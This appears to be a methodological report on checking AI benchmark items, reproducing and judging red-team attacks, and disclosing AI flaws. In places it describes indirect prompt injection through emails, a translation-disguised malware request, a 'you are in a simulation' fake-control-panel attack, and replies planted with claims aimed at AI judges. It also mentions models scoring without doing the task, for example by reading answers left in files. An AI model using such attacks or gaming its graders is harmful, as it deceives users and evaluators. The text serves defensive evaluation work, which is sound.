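People also read the logs, the complete records of what the model saw and did, to confirm that a capable model or a person could finish the task. If a task tells a model to search a folder and the search command isn't installed, the model scores zero, which looks like low ability. Reading the logs of successes as well as failures can reveal the opposite fault, in which a model gets the points without doing the work, perhaps by finding the answer in a file that the task's author forgot to remove.

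Finally, the contributor ran a leading model on the new program and checked that its score was within 5% of the published one. Abbas and colleagues don't say whether this means five percentage points or 5% of the published score, which would be 2.5 points for a model at 50%. A larger difference led to an investigation. This happened fairly often, because papers tend to leave out details such as the exact model version or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are.

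Agreement with a published score shows that the new program behaves like the old one, but the scores will also match if the contributor copied a bug from the original scorer. Abbas and colleagues mention buggy reference programs as a recurring problem, so maintainers still need to read a sample of the marked answers themselves.

### How many items a comparison needs

To save money, contributors often ran only a random sample of the benchmark that cost at most $100 or covered 10–20% of the data. With samples this small, a limit of five percentage points will often reject programs that work.

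Suppose a model's true accuracy on a benchmark is 50%, and a contributor tests a correct program on 100 randomly chosen items. The standard error, which measures how far the result typically strays by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of items. In this example it is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 points. The score will fall more than 5 points from the true value about 27% of the time, so a check that allows only a 5-point difference will reject a correct program that often.

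For a 95% chance that the measured accuracy is within 5 points of the true accuracy, 1.96 standard errors must equal 0.05. At 50% accuracy, this requires n = 1.96² × 0.25/0.05², which rounds up to 385 items. Fewer items are needed when the model does very well or very badly, and 139 are enough at 90% accuracy.

Testing on too few items also lets faulty programs pass, such as a scorer that wrongly rejects some good answers and makes the model's accuracy appear to be 40% instead of 50%.

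| Items tested | Correct programs that fail | Programs 10 points too low that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 18% |
| 385 | 5% | 2% |

These figures are correct only if the published score is exact. If that score also came from a single run on a different 100 items, a correct program would fail about 44% of the time.

A contributor who can't afford 385 items could run 100 items four times each, but this helps only if the model's answers vary from run to run. If the model always solves half of the items and never solves the others, repeating them adds no information, and the contributor needs different items. If the model has an even chance of solving each item on every run, repeating items is nearly as good as adding new ones. Abbas and colleagues suggest checking this by running 100 items ten times each, then comparing the variation within each item, divided by the planned number of runs,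 with the variation between items. Once the within-item figure is much smaller than the between-item figure, further repetition wastes money.

If the original program is available, it is usually better to run it and the new one on the same items with the same model. Abbas and colleagues use this paired method to compare models, and the arithmetic is the same for programs. If the two programs give different results on only 10 of 100 items, five in each direction, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, compared with 7 if each program ran on its own random 100 items. The contributor also gets a list of ten items to read, which is far more useful than knowing only that a total is 6 points too low.

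On a small budget, a sensible rule is to investigate any difference of more than 5 points but never to reject a test automatically because of it. For tasks that take a model hours, running even 100 items may cost too much, and reviewers will have to rely mostly on reading the logs carefully.

### Open and closed review

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam worked in private, but some projects review contributions in public. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large example, BIG-bench. About 450 authors contributed 204 groups of tasks for language models through pull requests on GitHub, where reviewers commented under their account names and anyone could read the discussion.

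Open review leaves a record, so someone who doubts an answer years later can see whether a reviewer raised the same doubt and how the author replied. Reviewers may also read more carefully when their names are attached to an approval. But a doctoral student may hesitate to tell a well-known professor in public that his question is wrong. Open review also puts the answers on the internet from the first day, where developers' crawlers can collect them for training.

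Closed review allows a held-out set and makes blunt criticism easier, but outsiders have to trust that the reviewers were careful. Humanity's Last Exam published its instructions, which was unusually helpful because readers could see that nobody had promised to verify the answers. No study seems to have put the same items through both open and closed review and counted the remaining errors.

Projects can combine private and open review by recording reviewers' names privately and publishing, for each test item, how many people solved it independently and whether they agreed. They can release the whole discussion when they retire an item. Fully open review seems better for public test items that contain nothing dangerous, since there is little reason for secrecy.

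### A procedure for maintainers

1. Ask the contributor for the question, the answer, a worked solution, sources, and any assumptions or dates on which the answer depends.
2. Run automatic checks for format and duplicates, then put the question to several models. Keep their answers, but don't show them to the reviewers.
3. Have a qualified person solve the question without seeing the answer key. If the result differs from the key, send both solutions to the author and to a second expert. Reject the item if they can't agree on a clear wording and a single answer.
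4. Compare the key with the models' answers. If several models agree on a different answer, ask another expert to solve the question, even if the first reviewer agreed with the key.
5. For code, test the scorer on answers that are known to be right and wrong, compare the program with the original on the same items, and read logs of both successes and failures.
6. Before release, give a random sample of accepted items to people who had no part in the review, and publish the result with the sample size and the definition of an error. If 60 items contain no faults, the fault rate in the whole set is probably below 5%.
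7. Release the set under a version number and never change that version. Anyone who reports a score should name the version.
8. Keep a permanent address for corrections. Let the author respond within a fixed time, and give the decision to someone who didn't approve the item originally.
9. Publish accepted corrections together as a new version, with a list of what changed and why. If only an answer key has changed, the project can mark the models' saved replies again. If the wording has changed, it has to run the models again.
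10. Report scores on both versions for at least a few models, so that readers can separate an improvement in the models from a repair to the test.

A small project may have to skip some of these steps. Independent solving should be the last step it drops, because the others mostly find faults in the form of a question or the behaviour of a program. If the project has money to solve only 200 of 1,000 items, the maintainers can release those 200 as the verified set and label the rest as unchecked.

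## Checking that a reported attack or flaw is real

Reviewers have to run an attack to know whether it succeeds, whereas a specialist can check a test item by working out the answer. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) proposes a method for reviewing software flaws with AI models. It describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that a reported flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was real, even though some had been instructed to argue against it. The flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the program reacted to malformed ones. A single practical test showed that it did not exist.

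A single run of an attack is much weaker evidence when the target is a language model, because the model's replies vary. The maintainer has to decide exactly which system to test, how many times to run the attack, and what counts as success.

### Recreating the contributor's conditions

A model's name doesn't fully identify the system being tested. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also counts the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the temperature, the limit on reply length, and the method for choosing each word as part of the system. Some attacks consist entirely of changing these settings. If a contributor removed the system prompt before testing, her finding may hold for the bare model but not for the product customers use.

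How a tester gets access to a model can matter just as much. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs an online arena where members of the public attack AI models for prizes. One of its competitions covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user never asked for. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that the organisers asked some companies to turn off the extra filters they normally put around their models. An attack that won a prize there could therefore fail against the same company's commercial service.

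A maintainer should ask for the dated model version, the settings, the access route, the date, and the whole conversation with any attached files. She should first reproduce those conditions, starting a new conversation for each run, and then repeat the test under the conditions an ordinary user would have. If the developer has withdrawn that version, she should record the result as "could not test" rather than "false".

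Complete logs also make cherry-picking harder. McGregor and colleagues point out that participants in the DEF CON 32 contest in 2024 could not show the judges only the model's failures, because the software recorded every prompt and reply.

### How many times to rerun an attack

Suppose an attack succeeds one time in five. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A maintainer who gives up after ten failures will wrongly reject about one such attack in nine.

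After ten straight failures, she can rule out success rates above about 26% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. If the true success rate is p, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − p)¹⁰, which equals 0.05 when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

| Failures in a row | Success rates ruled out (95% bound) | Chance of this if the attack works 1 time in 5 | Chance of this if it works 1 time in 100 |
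|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Above 45% | 33% | 95% |
| 10 | Above 26% | 11% | 90% |
| 14 | Above 19% | 4% | 87% |
| 59 | Above 5% | Almost none | 55% |
| 299 | Above 1% | Almost none | 5% |

How many runs the maintainer needs depends on the claim. Ines, the doctoral student in the earlier example, said that her disguised request for malware worked nine times in ten. Ten straight failures would be enough to reject that figure. If the maintainer instead runs the prompt 100 times and gets 20 successes, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%, so the attack is real but much less reliable than Ines claimed.

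Contributors often find an attack by trying thousands of prompts, and some will succeed by luck. If someone tries 5,000 prompts and each has a 0.1% chance of success, about five will succeed. All five outputs are genuine, and a screenshot of any of them would look convincing. But if the maintainer reruns each of the five prompts ten times, she has only about a 5% chance of seeing any of them succeed again.

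She must count these reruns separately from the search. If she adds the original success to ten failed reruns, she gets one success in 11, or 9%, for an attack whose true rate is 0.1%. Smaller searches cause the same problem. Suppose a contributor writes 20 versions of a prompt, each with a true success rate of 20%, and tries each ten times. There is a 49% chance that at least one version will succeed five or more times. If he reports only that version, he will believe it works at least half the time.

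Gray Swan's competition judged each attack only once per model because there were so many. When Dziemian and colleagues later reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, including on the models each had originally beaten, many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. At these success rates, one failed rerun is very weak evidence against a contributor.

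A report should also specify how many tries each success took. An attack with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries, so one researcher could report 1% and another 63% for the same attack. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such figures to judging a new medicine by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate.

### Deciding whether a reply counts as a success

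The measured success rate depends heavily on who or what judges the replies, so a project needs a written rule for judging them before anyone reads the output. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the criterion a project cares about from the judge it uses, which may be a program or a person. A precise rule isn't necessarily a good one. Their example is a rule that counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", which anyone could apply consistently but which has nothing to do with safety.

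When an attack is supposed to make an agent do something, a program can often check whether it did. *GreyZone* (2026), a benchmark of 46 attack scenarios in ten applications, checks this using records of what ran and the state of the application afterwards. If an agent claims to have transferred money, the account balance is better evidence than the claim. The results of such checks are hard to dispute, but this kind of program can't determine whether advice is dangerous or a story is hateful.

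#### Automated judges

Gray Swan's competition on hidden instructions used a program and an AI judge to check attacks. The program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. The AI judge scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply concealed the attack from the user. An attack had to score above 7 on every criterion used. The organisers chose this threshold based on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

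About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the program's check, and about 53% of those also satisfied the AI judge, which gives the published success rate of 8.5%. A project that required only the forbidden action, without concealment, would have reported nearly twice that rate from the same attempts.

When real successes are rare, even a small error rate can make most reported successes false. In the search of 5,000 tries with five real successes, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of harmless replies will add about 50 false ones, so only about 9% of the reported successes will be real.

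If people have checked a sample of the judge's decisions, a maintainer can correct the overall rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (h − f),

where h is the share of harmful replies that the judge recognises and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. With h = 90%, f = 10% and a measured rate of 26%, the true rate is 20%. This works only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on the sample and on the new replies. If two models both have a true rate of 20%, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of one model's harmless replies and 15% of the other's, it will report 22% and 30%. The second model will look less safe because of the judge.

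#### Human raters

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse data for red-teaming. Most trusted human judgement more than an AI judge, but only eight reported using human judgement in their evaluations, mainly because of the volume of data. One worked on competitions with more than two million conversations. Another complained that AI judges gave different scores to the same prompt, and used three automatic evaluators to reduce the problem. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and all had a background in computer science, so the findings reflect academic research more than how companies handle reports.

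The interviewees also described replies that even a careful person would find hard to classify. A model may refuse at first and then provide the forbidden information anyway, or it may give bomb instructions that are entirely made up. A written rule can settle the first case by having raters judge the most harmful part of the reply. For the second, the rule can have raters record separately whether the model tried to help and whether the help would work.

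Two people should rate each reply without seeing each other's answers, and the project should publish how often they agreed. The raw percentage can be misleading. Suppose two raters read 100 replies, agree that 80 are harmless and 10 are harmful, and disagree about the other 10. They agree 90% of the time. But each called 15% of the replies harmful, so they would have agreed about 74.5% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

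κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In this example, the raters agreed on only half of the 20 replies that at least one of them thought harmful.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that most interviewees had no particular criteria for choosing raters. Some used students or colleagues, and one hired anonymous workers online but worried that they might rush the work to earn money. High agreement among three colleagues from the same laboratory doesn't show that other people would agree with them.

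#### Expert panels

An expert panel can examine a report's argument as well as the model's reply. At DEF CON 32, the judges asked whether a reported flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. They began with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. They returned most reports at that first stage because the flaw seemed insignificant. The panel could also consult legal experts.

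This took a lot of work for 200 reports and would be impractical for 200,000 attempts. A large project can let programs and AI judges handle the clear cases and have people review appeals, borderline scores, severe findings and anything that earns a large prize. It should also recheck a random sample of the automatic rejections.

### Satisfying the judge without causing harm

Participants in a competition try to satisfy the judge, which may be easier than making a model do real harm. In Gray Swan's competition on hidden instructions, they could see the whole earlier conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. They could also read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. This access helps them find attacks, but it also lets them learn what the judge accepts.

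A judge that looks for a forbidden command may count an attack as successful even if the agent issued the command with arguments that could never work. An AI judge may give full marks to a confident but nonsensical answer about explosives. An attacker might also get the model to include a claim, aimed at the judge, that the reply meets every criterion. The organisers withheld the attacker's text from the AI judge, which removes one way to influence it, but the model's reply can still contain such a claim.

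Prizes can also encourage people to submit in bulk. The DEF CON judges introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, and participants realised they could collect the awards by mass-producing jailbreaks. At the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required evidence of a more general failure, which could earn $500.

Scoring errors that are acceptable in a game shouldn't be carried into a benchmark or a public warning. After a larger Gray Swan competition in 2025, the organisers used a stricter AI judge before choosing attacks for a permanent test set, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). A maintainer can also have someone read a sample of accepted attacks and ask what a real attacker would have gained from each.

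### Disagreement between cultures

Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge run by Google with universities and other organisations, asked people to find harmless-looking prompts, such as "a person sleeping in a pool of red paint", that made image generators produce harmful pictures. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes a picture of a cat's eye that some participants from sub-Saharan Africa considered potentially unsafe. Local beliefs connect cats with witchcraft, and the picture might frighten children or superstitious adults. A rater in Oslo might see the same details and consider the picture safe. Both judgements may be right, because the raters are predicting the effects on different viewers.

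Law causes similar disagreements. One researcher whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed struggled to classify prompts about smoking cannabis because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Others could not decide whether reproducing a song's lyrics violated copyright.

A maintainer can often find out whether a disagreement between raters is cultural by asking for their reasons. If a rater changes her answer after learning that a chemical is harmless, she had made a factual mistake. If both raters accept the same facts and still disagree, the project should keep both judgements. A useful record includes each rater's answer and reason, the rule they applied, and, with their consent, the country, language or expertise relevant to the case. A developer learns much more from "Four of five raters in Lagos and none of five in Oslo called this harmful" than from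 "40% harmful". The record should give the number of raters because five people can't represent a city.

A majority vote can hide disagreement between groups of raters. With eight raters from Europe and two from Nigeria, the Nigerians would be outvoted whenever the two groups disagreed, however serious the harm in Nigeria. The project still has to decide whether to accept the finding, but it can limit its acceptance to particular users or places.

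### One lucky output or a wider flaw

The most common reason for rejecting a report at DEF CON 32 was that it gave one example of a known type of failure without showing a systematic flaw. Language models occasionally fail at almost anything, so a single bad reply gives the developer little to work on.

To find out how far Ines's attack extends, a maintainer could apply the same translation disguise to 20 different requests for malware and run each five times. If 20 of the 100 runs succeed, the average is 20% whether four requests succeed every time and the other 16 never do, or every request succeeds about once. In the first case, the maintainer should look for what the four have in common. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature barely changed the average success rate of a single try, except at the highest settings, but made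 the rates for individual prompts much more varied.

She should also send the same requests without the disguise. If the model writes the malware anyway, it has a flaw, but Ines's trick isn't the cause. Rewording the disguise, translating it and moving it to a different point in the conversation will show whether the attack depends on its exact wording.

Testing an attack on other models can show how far a weakness extends. In Gray Swan's data, the 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models. None of the attacks from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A finding can therefore be real even if the attack fails on another model, but success against a well-defended model is a good reason to check the others.

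### Rating severity

A project should rate how often an attack works separately from how much harm it does, then combine the two ratings. An attack that extracts another customer's medical records once in a hundred tries is much more serious than one that makes a chatbot swear nine times in ten, especially if the attacker can keep trying for free.

The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the attack. Someone typing into a chatbot can try 100 times. An attacker who hides instructions in an email may get only one try per recipient, but can send 10,000 emails, and a 1% success rate would produce about 100 victims.

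Maintainers should also consider what the attacker needs to know, and give a lower severity rating to an attack that needs information only an insider would have. Gray Swan's participants saw details that a real attacker would usually have to discover, such as the user's earlier messages and the name of the tool to misuse. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

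Checking a report also means judging whether the output would really help someone do harm. One interviewee pointed out that only professionals could assess instructions for making poison gas, yet none of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. A project without a suitable expert can mark such a finding "potentially severe, not confirmed" and pass it privately to someone qualified. Nobody should test the instructions by following them. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

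### Deciding whether two attacks are the same flaw

Identical submissions are easy to remove. Gray Swan's organisers computed a short fingerprint of each attack's text and discarded repeats for the same model and scenario. But adding a full stop changes the fingerprint, so this method catches only exact copies.

One analysis looked for near copies using software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It linked any two attacks with a similarity score above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The largest group contained 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, all submitted by one person. Each told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented a fake control panel. The organisers of the 2025 competition did a similar analysis with a threshold of 0.9. Both thresholds are arbitrary places to divide one flaw from another, and similarly worded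 attacks may work for different reasons.

An experiment can provide better evidence of whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. If two contributors use different disguises, the maintainer can try each disguise on the other's forbidden requests. If both work on the same requests and stop working after the same change to the instructions, they probably exploit one weakness. After a developer attempts a fix, she can learn more by rerunning both attacks along with reworded versions. For an attack that used to work one time in five, 14 straight failures would be fairly good evidence that something had changed. The reworded versions help show whether the developer did more than block the two original prompts.

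Even then, the answer may be uncertain. A project can keep a separate record for each attack and link the records under one suspected flaw, which makes it easy to split the group later. Who gets paid for overlapping reports is a separate decision, and the hope of avoiding a second payment shouldn't influence the technical judgement.

### Public exercises compared

Public red-teaming exercises have handled these decisions in very different ways.

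| Exercise | Scale | First judge | Accepted findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Nibbler, first two rounds, 2023–24 | About 1,500 prompt–image pairs, then about 3,000 examples | Participants, who labelled the harm themselves | Organisers' account gives no confirmed total |
| DEF CON 32, 2024 | 495 participants, 200 reports | Panel of experts | No total given; $7,400 paid |
| NIST ARIA pilot, 2024 | 457 people enrolled, three language models | Not described | No total given |
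| Singapore's challenge, 2024 | Nine countries and languages | Not described | No total given |
| Gray Swan agent challenge, 2025 | Almost 2,000 participants, about 1.8 million attempts | AI judges | Over 62,000 |
| Gray Swan hidden-instruction competition, late 2025 | 464 participants, 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions | A program and an AI judge | 8,648 |

Adversarial Nibbler was good at collecting ideas that a central team might miss. More than 70% of participants in its first round were in North America and Europe, and none were in Africa. The organisers then ran events in Ghana and Nigeria, and 83 of the 111 participants in the second round came from sub-Saharan Africa. Participants chose the harmful image and answered four questions about it, so the person reporting a harm was also the first to judge it. That is reasonable for gathering possible harms, but a project would need other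 raters before using the labels to measure how unsafe a model is. Aroyo and Smith-Loud describe only one example of contested harm, the cat's eye.

At DEF CON 31 in 2023, more than 2,000 visitors took short turns at laptops, attempting set challenges against chatbots from several companies. In the 2024 contest, participants had to submit a written argument with evidence, and the main dispute was about what evidence was enough. One security engineer was annoyed when the judges rejected his single successful prompts, and again when they stopped paying for single jailbreaks. After several discussions, he produced more systematic evidence and earned $2,350, including two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. Volunteers also helped participants present their case to the judges. Changing the rules midway probably improved the reports, but a project that does this should apply the old terms to work already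 submitted.

The exercise connected with ARIA, a programme of the US standards agency NIST, was open to any US resident aged 18 or over. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), participants tried to make AI systems give harmful food advice, produce faulty travel plans or reveal the endings of films. Spoilers suit a public test because judges can recognise them easily and a leaked attack does little damage. Participants in Singapore's challenge looked for harms specific to certain languages and cultures, and such harms are much harder to judge. Kennedy and colleagues describe the design of both exercises but give no record of disputes.

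In 2025, OpenAI ran a $500,000 challenge to find previously unknown flaws in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. A panel of experts judged the entries. Judges can run exactly the same model as the contributor when the weights are open, which removes one common excuse for a failed reproduction, though they still need the same settings. A drawback of open weights is that the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

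Gray Swan's two competitions have the clearest counts, but their success rates depend on what is counted. In the 2025 challenge, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, yet *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives an average success rate of 12.7%. That rate is per user session, and one session can include many attempts. In the later competition, judges accepted about 13% of submissions, which was only 3.2% of all attempts, because participants submitted only what they thought had worked. The 2025 challenge let participants appeal the AI judge's decisions to experts at the UK AI Security Institute or its US counterpart. Organisers who offer appeals should publish how many people appealed and how many decisions changed, because outsiders have few other ways to assess the first judge.

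The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports that Gray Swan has continued to run the hidden-instruction competition, with rounds up to August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan bounty for attacks on the kind of agent software that companies deploy. Greater realism should make it harder to win with an output that merely looks harmful. It also makes it more important to rerun attacks on test accounts with invented data, because reproducing one on a live account could delete somebody's files.

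## Deciding whom to tell and when to publish

Once a maintainer has confirmed a flaw, she has to tell the people who can fix it without telling people who would exploit it. Software security has an established routine for this, but only part of it suits AI models.

### How coordinated disclosure works

CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* comes from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.) It describes a process that usually runs as follows:

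1. A finder discovers a flaw and writes down how to reproduce it.
2. A reporter, often the same person, sends this privately to the vendor that makes the product. If she can't reach the vendor or needs help, she can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. The vendor prepares a repair, and the reporter confirms that it works.
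5. They publish the flaw and the repair, ideally together.
6. The people who run the software install the repair.

CERT/CC adapted these phases from ISO/IEC 30111, an international standard on how vendors handle reports internally. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers vendors' dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories. Everyone involved keeps asking what to do next and who else needs to know. Their work is finished when no further action is needed and everyone who needs to know has been told.

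The embargo often has a time limit. CERT/CC has traditionally allowed 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days common. Researchers have used the 90-day limit for AI too. In 2023, a group from Google and several universities found a way to make ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. According to Cattell and colleagues, the group told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing.

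Attackers may start using a flaw during the embargo, which is a strong reason to publish sooner. Somebody else may discover it, or one of the people who know may leak it. Leaks become more likely as more parties join and the embargo gets longer. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking the flaw in any month. The chance of at least one leak is then about 9% for three organisations over three months, and about 45% for ten organisations over six months.

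### What changes with AI models

One attack may work on several developers' models. Ordinary software has a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty component, but the component's maintainer can often write one patch for all of them. AI developers usually have to find their own fixes, and they finish at different times. If the first to finish announces its fix, attackers will try the same method on the other developers' models.

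Coordination also gets harder as the group grows. If a reporter and three developers all talk directly, there are six pairs to coordinate, and with ten developers there are 55. If a coordinator passes messages between them, only four or 11 links are needed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends centres that would distribute reports by tag, so that Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3" and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". Any subscriber could leak a report, so such a centre would need to check who subscribes and limit who receives working attacks.

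An AI developer may also be unable to fix a weakness completely. It might reduce an attack's success rate from 60% to 10%, and the weakness might return in the next model. Cattell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep the evidence from accepted reports and repeat the tests periodically. The reporter and the developer should agree early on what counts as fixed. They might choose a success rate below 5% on reworded versions of the attack, which they could establish with 95% confidence if the attack failed 59 times in a row.

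Publishing attack prompts can also make them less useful as a test, because the developer can then train its model to refuse them, deliberately or by accident, without removing the underlying weakness. Sending them to the developer privately carries the same risk, so a project with 200 prompts can send 100, chosen at random, and keep the rest to test the fix. Suppose both halves originally succeeded 40% of the time. If the shared half succeeds 5% of the time after the developer's changes and the withheld half 35%, the model has mostly learned to refuse the shared prompts.

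### The developers' current policies

Contributors often can't find out in advance when they may publish. Piao and colleagues found disclosure guidelines in 56% of the vendor policies that mentioned AI risks and in 50% of those that didn't. A service commitment on response times appeared in 65% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 31% of the others.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge security reports within three business days. Under its November 2025 policy, it asks reporters to keep the details private while it works on a fix. Once it has "a solution or sufficient mitigation", it agrees on a publication timeline with the reporter. The policy sets no limit on how long the fix may take.

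OpenAI keeps more freedom for itself when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows it, in some circumstances, to inform the public or government agencies without the vendor's consent, and does not commit it to strict publication timelines. A community project could reasonably ask OpenAI for similar freedom. But the project should not attach a deadline to a report sent through OpenAI's encrypted channel for security incidents, because OpenAI requires people who use that channel to share their information unconditionally.

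Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but wants to coordinate the timing. In its bounty rules, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to the public or a third party until it confirms in writing that they may. It also states that researchers are free to report similar vulnerabilities. If an attack works on several companies' models, a project should still get a written agreement on what it may tell the other companies before it sends the full report.

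Both companies handle jailbreaks separately from security flaws. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a form for security problems, bounties on HackerOne, and an email address for jailbreaks and other safety concerns. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives the same email address, but a version Anthropic posted on HackerOne gives a different one, so contributors should check the address before sending anything sensitive. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) has a similar name but covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software.

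Choosing the wrong channel may matter less at OpenAI. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks*, reports that staff can move submissions between the safety and security bounties. But to qualify for the safety bounty, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a flaw must be consistently reproducible, allow an attacker to cause material harm, and have clear steps that would address it. An attack that works one time in five might not qualify, even if an attacker could keep trying.

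Vendors refuse AI reports for several reasons. Piao and colleagues counted eight vendors that excluded problems without enough demonstrable impact, seven that excluded expected model behaviour, five that excluded problems nobody could reproduce reliably, and two that excluded problems they couldn't patch. A developer may have good reason not to pay for such a report, but users may still need to know about the problem.

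### Proposals for a common process

Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure in 2024 to cover problems that ordinary vulnerability reporting leaves out, such as bias. A developer would first publish a model card, which states what the system is for, how well it should perform and which known problems are out of scope. A reporter would then submit examples that seem to contradict the card. The developer could reject them on the grounds that they didn't support the reporter's claim, the behaviour was out of scope, or the sample was misleading. The reporter could appeal any rejection to an independent panel.

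Suppose a company promises that its image generator has no demographic bias, and a reporter sends it 50 generated pictures of nurses, all women. The company replies that the reporter picked them from thousands of more varied pictures. The panel could examine the company's confidential data and decide who was right without publishing the data. In ordinary disclosure, a reporter whose claim the company rejects usually has to go public and hope to win support.

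Developers can object that they would lose the final say over their own products and have to open private data to outsiders. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from normal practice, in which vendors can often decide whether a flaw gets an official number. Researchers have the opposite worry, that a developer can escape criticism by writing a vague model card. To partly address this, Cattell and colleagues suggest regular reviews that would bring any sufficiently common use of a model into scope, even one the developer didn't intend. Somebody would still have to measure how people use the model, and the developer holds most of that data.

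The proposal also relies on reporters and developers settling most cases themselves, as they do in ordinary software. That may be optimistic for disagreements about bias or political speech. The 2024 DEF CON contest tested the framework, and its judges were kept busy by only 200 reports.

In a 2025 proposal on third-party flaw reports, Longpre and others objected that reporting was cumbersome and that the various systems did not work together. The proposal also informed the broad definition of a flaw that Longpre and colleagues later adopted for FLARE-AI, their reporting system. With a broad definition, reporters do not have to decide whether a problem is a security vulnerability, a safety hazard or something else, but recipients have more sorting to do, and some bug-bounty platforms handle only traditional security problems.

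### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations. OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only CERT/CC and Google asked about the reporter's plans to publish, although recipients considered this critical for deciding which reports to handle first. Longpre's team found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors. The team consulted the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed.

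FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

A reporter's first two answers in FLARE-AI determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and she can fill in up to 30. The system then produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw. The reporter can download the file and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI send it to the developers, agencies and databases she selects. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no central copy, which gives attackers less to steal.

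The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, who disagreed about how much the report form should ask. Developers wanted the exact model version, how the reporter had accessed it, and the reporter's country, because developers' legal duties vary by country. Security researchers warned that long forms would put people off. Academics pointed out that an outsider often can't tell whether a flaw comes from the training data or from hidden instructions. The team made most fields optional and added an "unknown" option, which was a sensible compromise. It also changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing.

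Sending one report to many recipients saves the reporter time but can waste theirs. If ten developers each spend an hour checking a false report, they lose ten hours in total. Some researchers also expected many reports that differed only slightly in wording. A contributor should therefore send a report only to developers whose models she has tested and to coordinators who can warn others.

Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting flaws they had already found, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it, but developers can still ignore a well-organised report. The experts also came mainly from North America and Europe.

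### Immediate publication, deadlines and secrecy

Immediate publication warns users at once and leaves little doubt about who published first. It works best for flaws that attackers can't use. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a common medicine, people need to know right away, and secrecy would only spare the developer embarrassment. But publishing a working attack gives it to criminals before the developer can respond. Many people already post jailbreaks on social media, and Longpre and colleagues think this is partly because official channels are hard to find.

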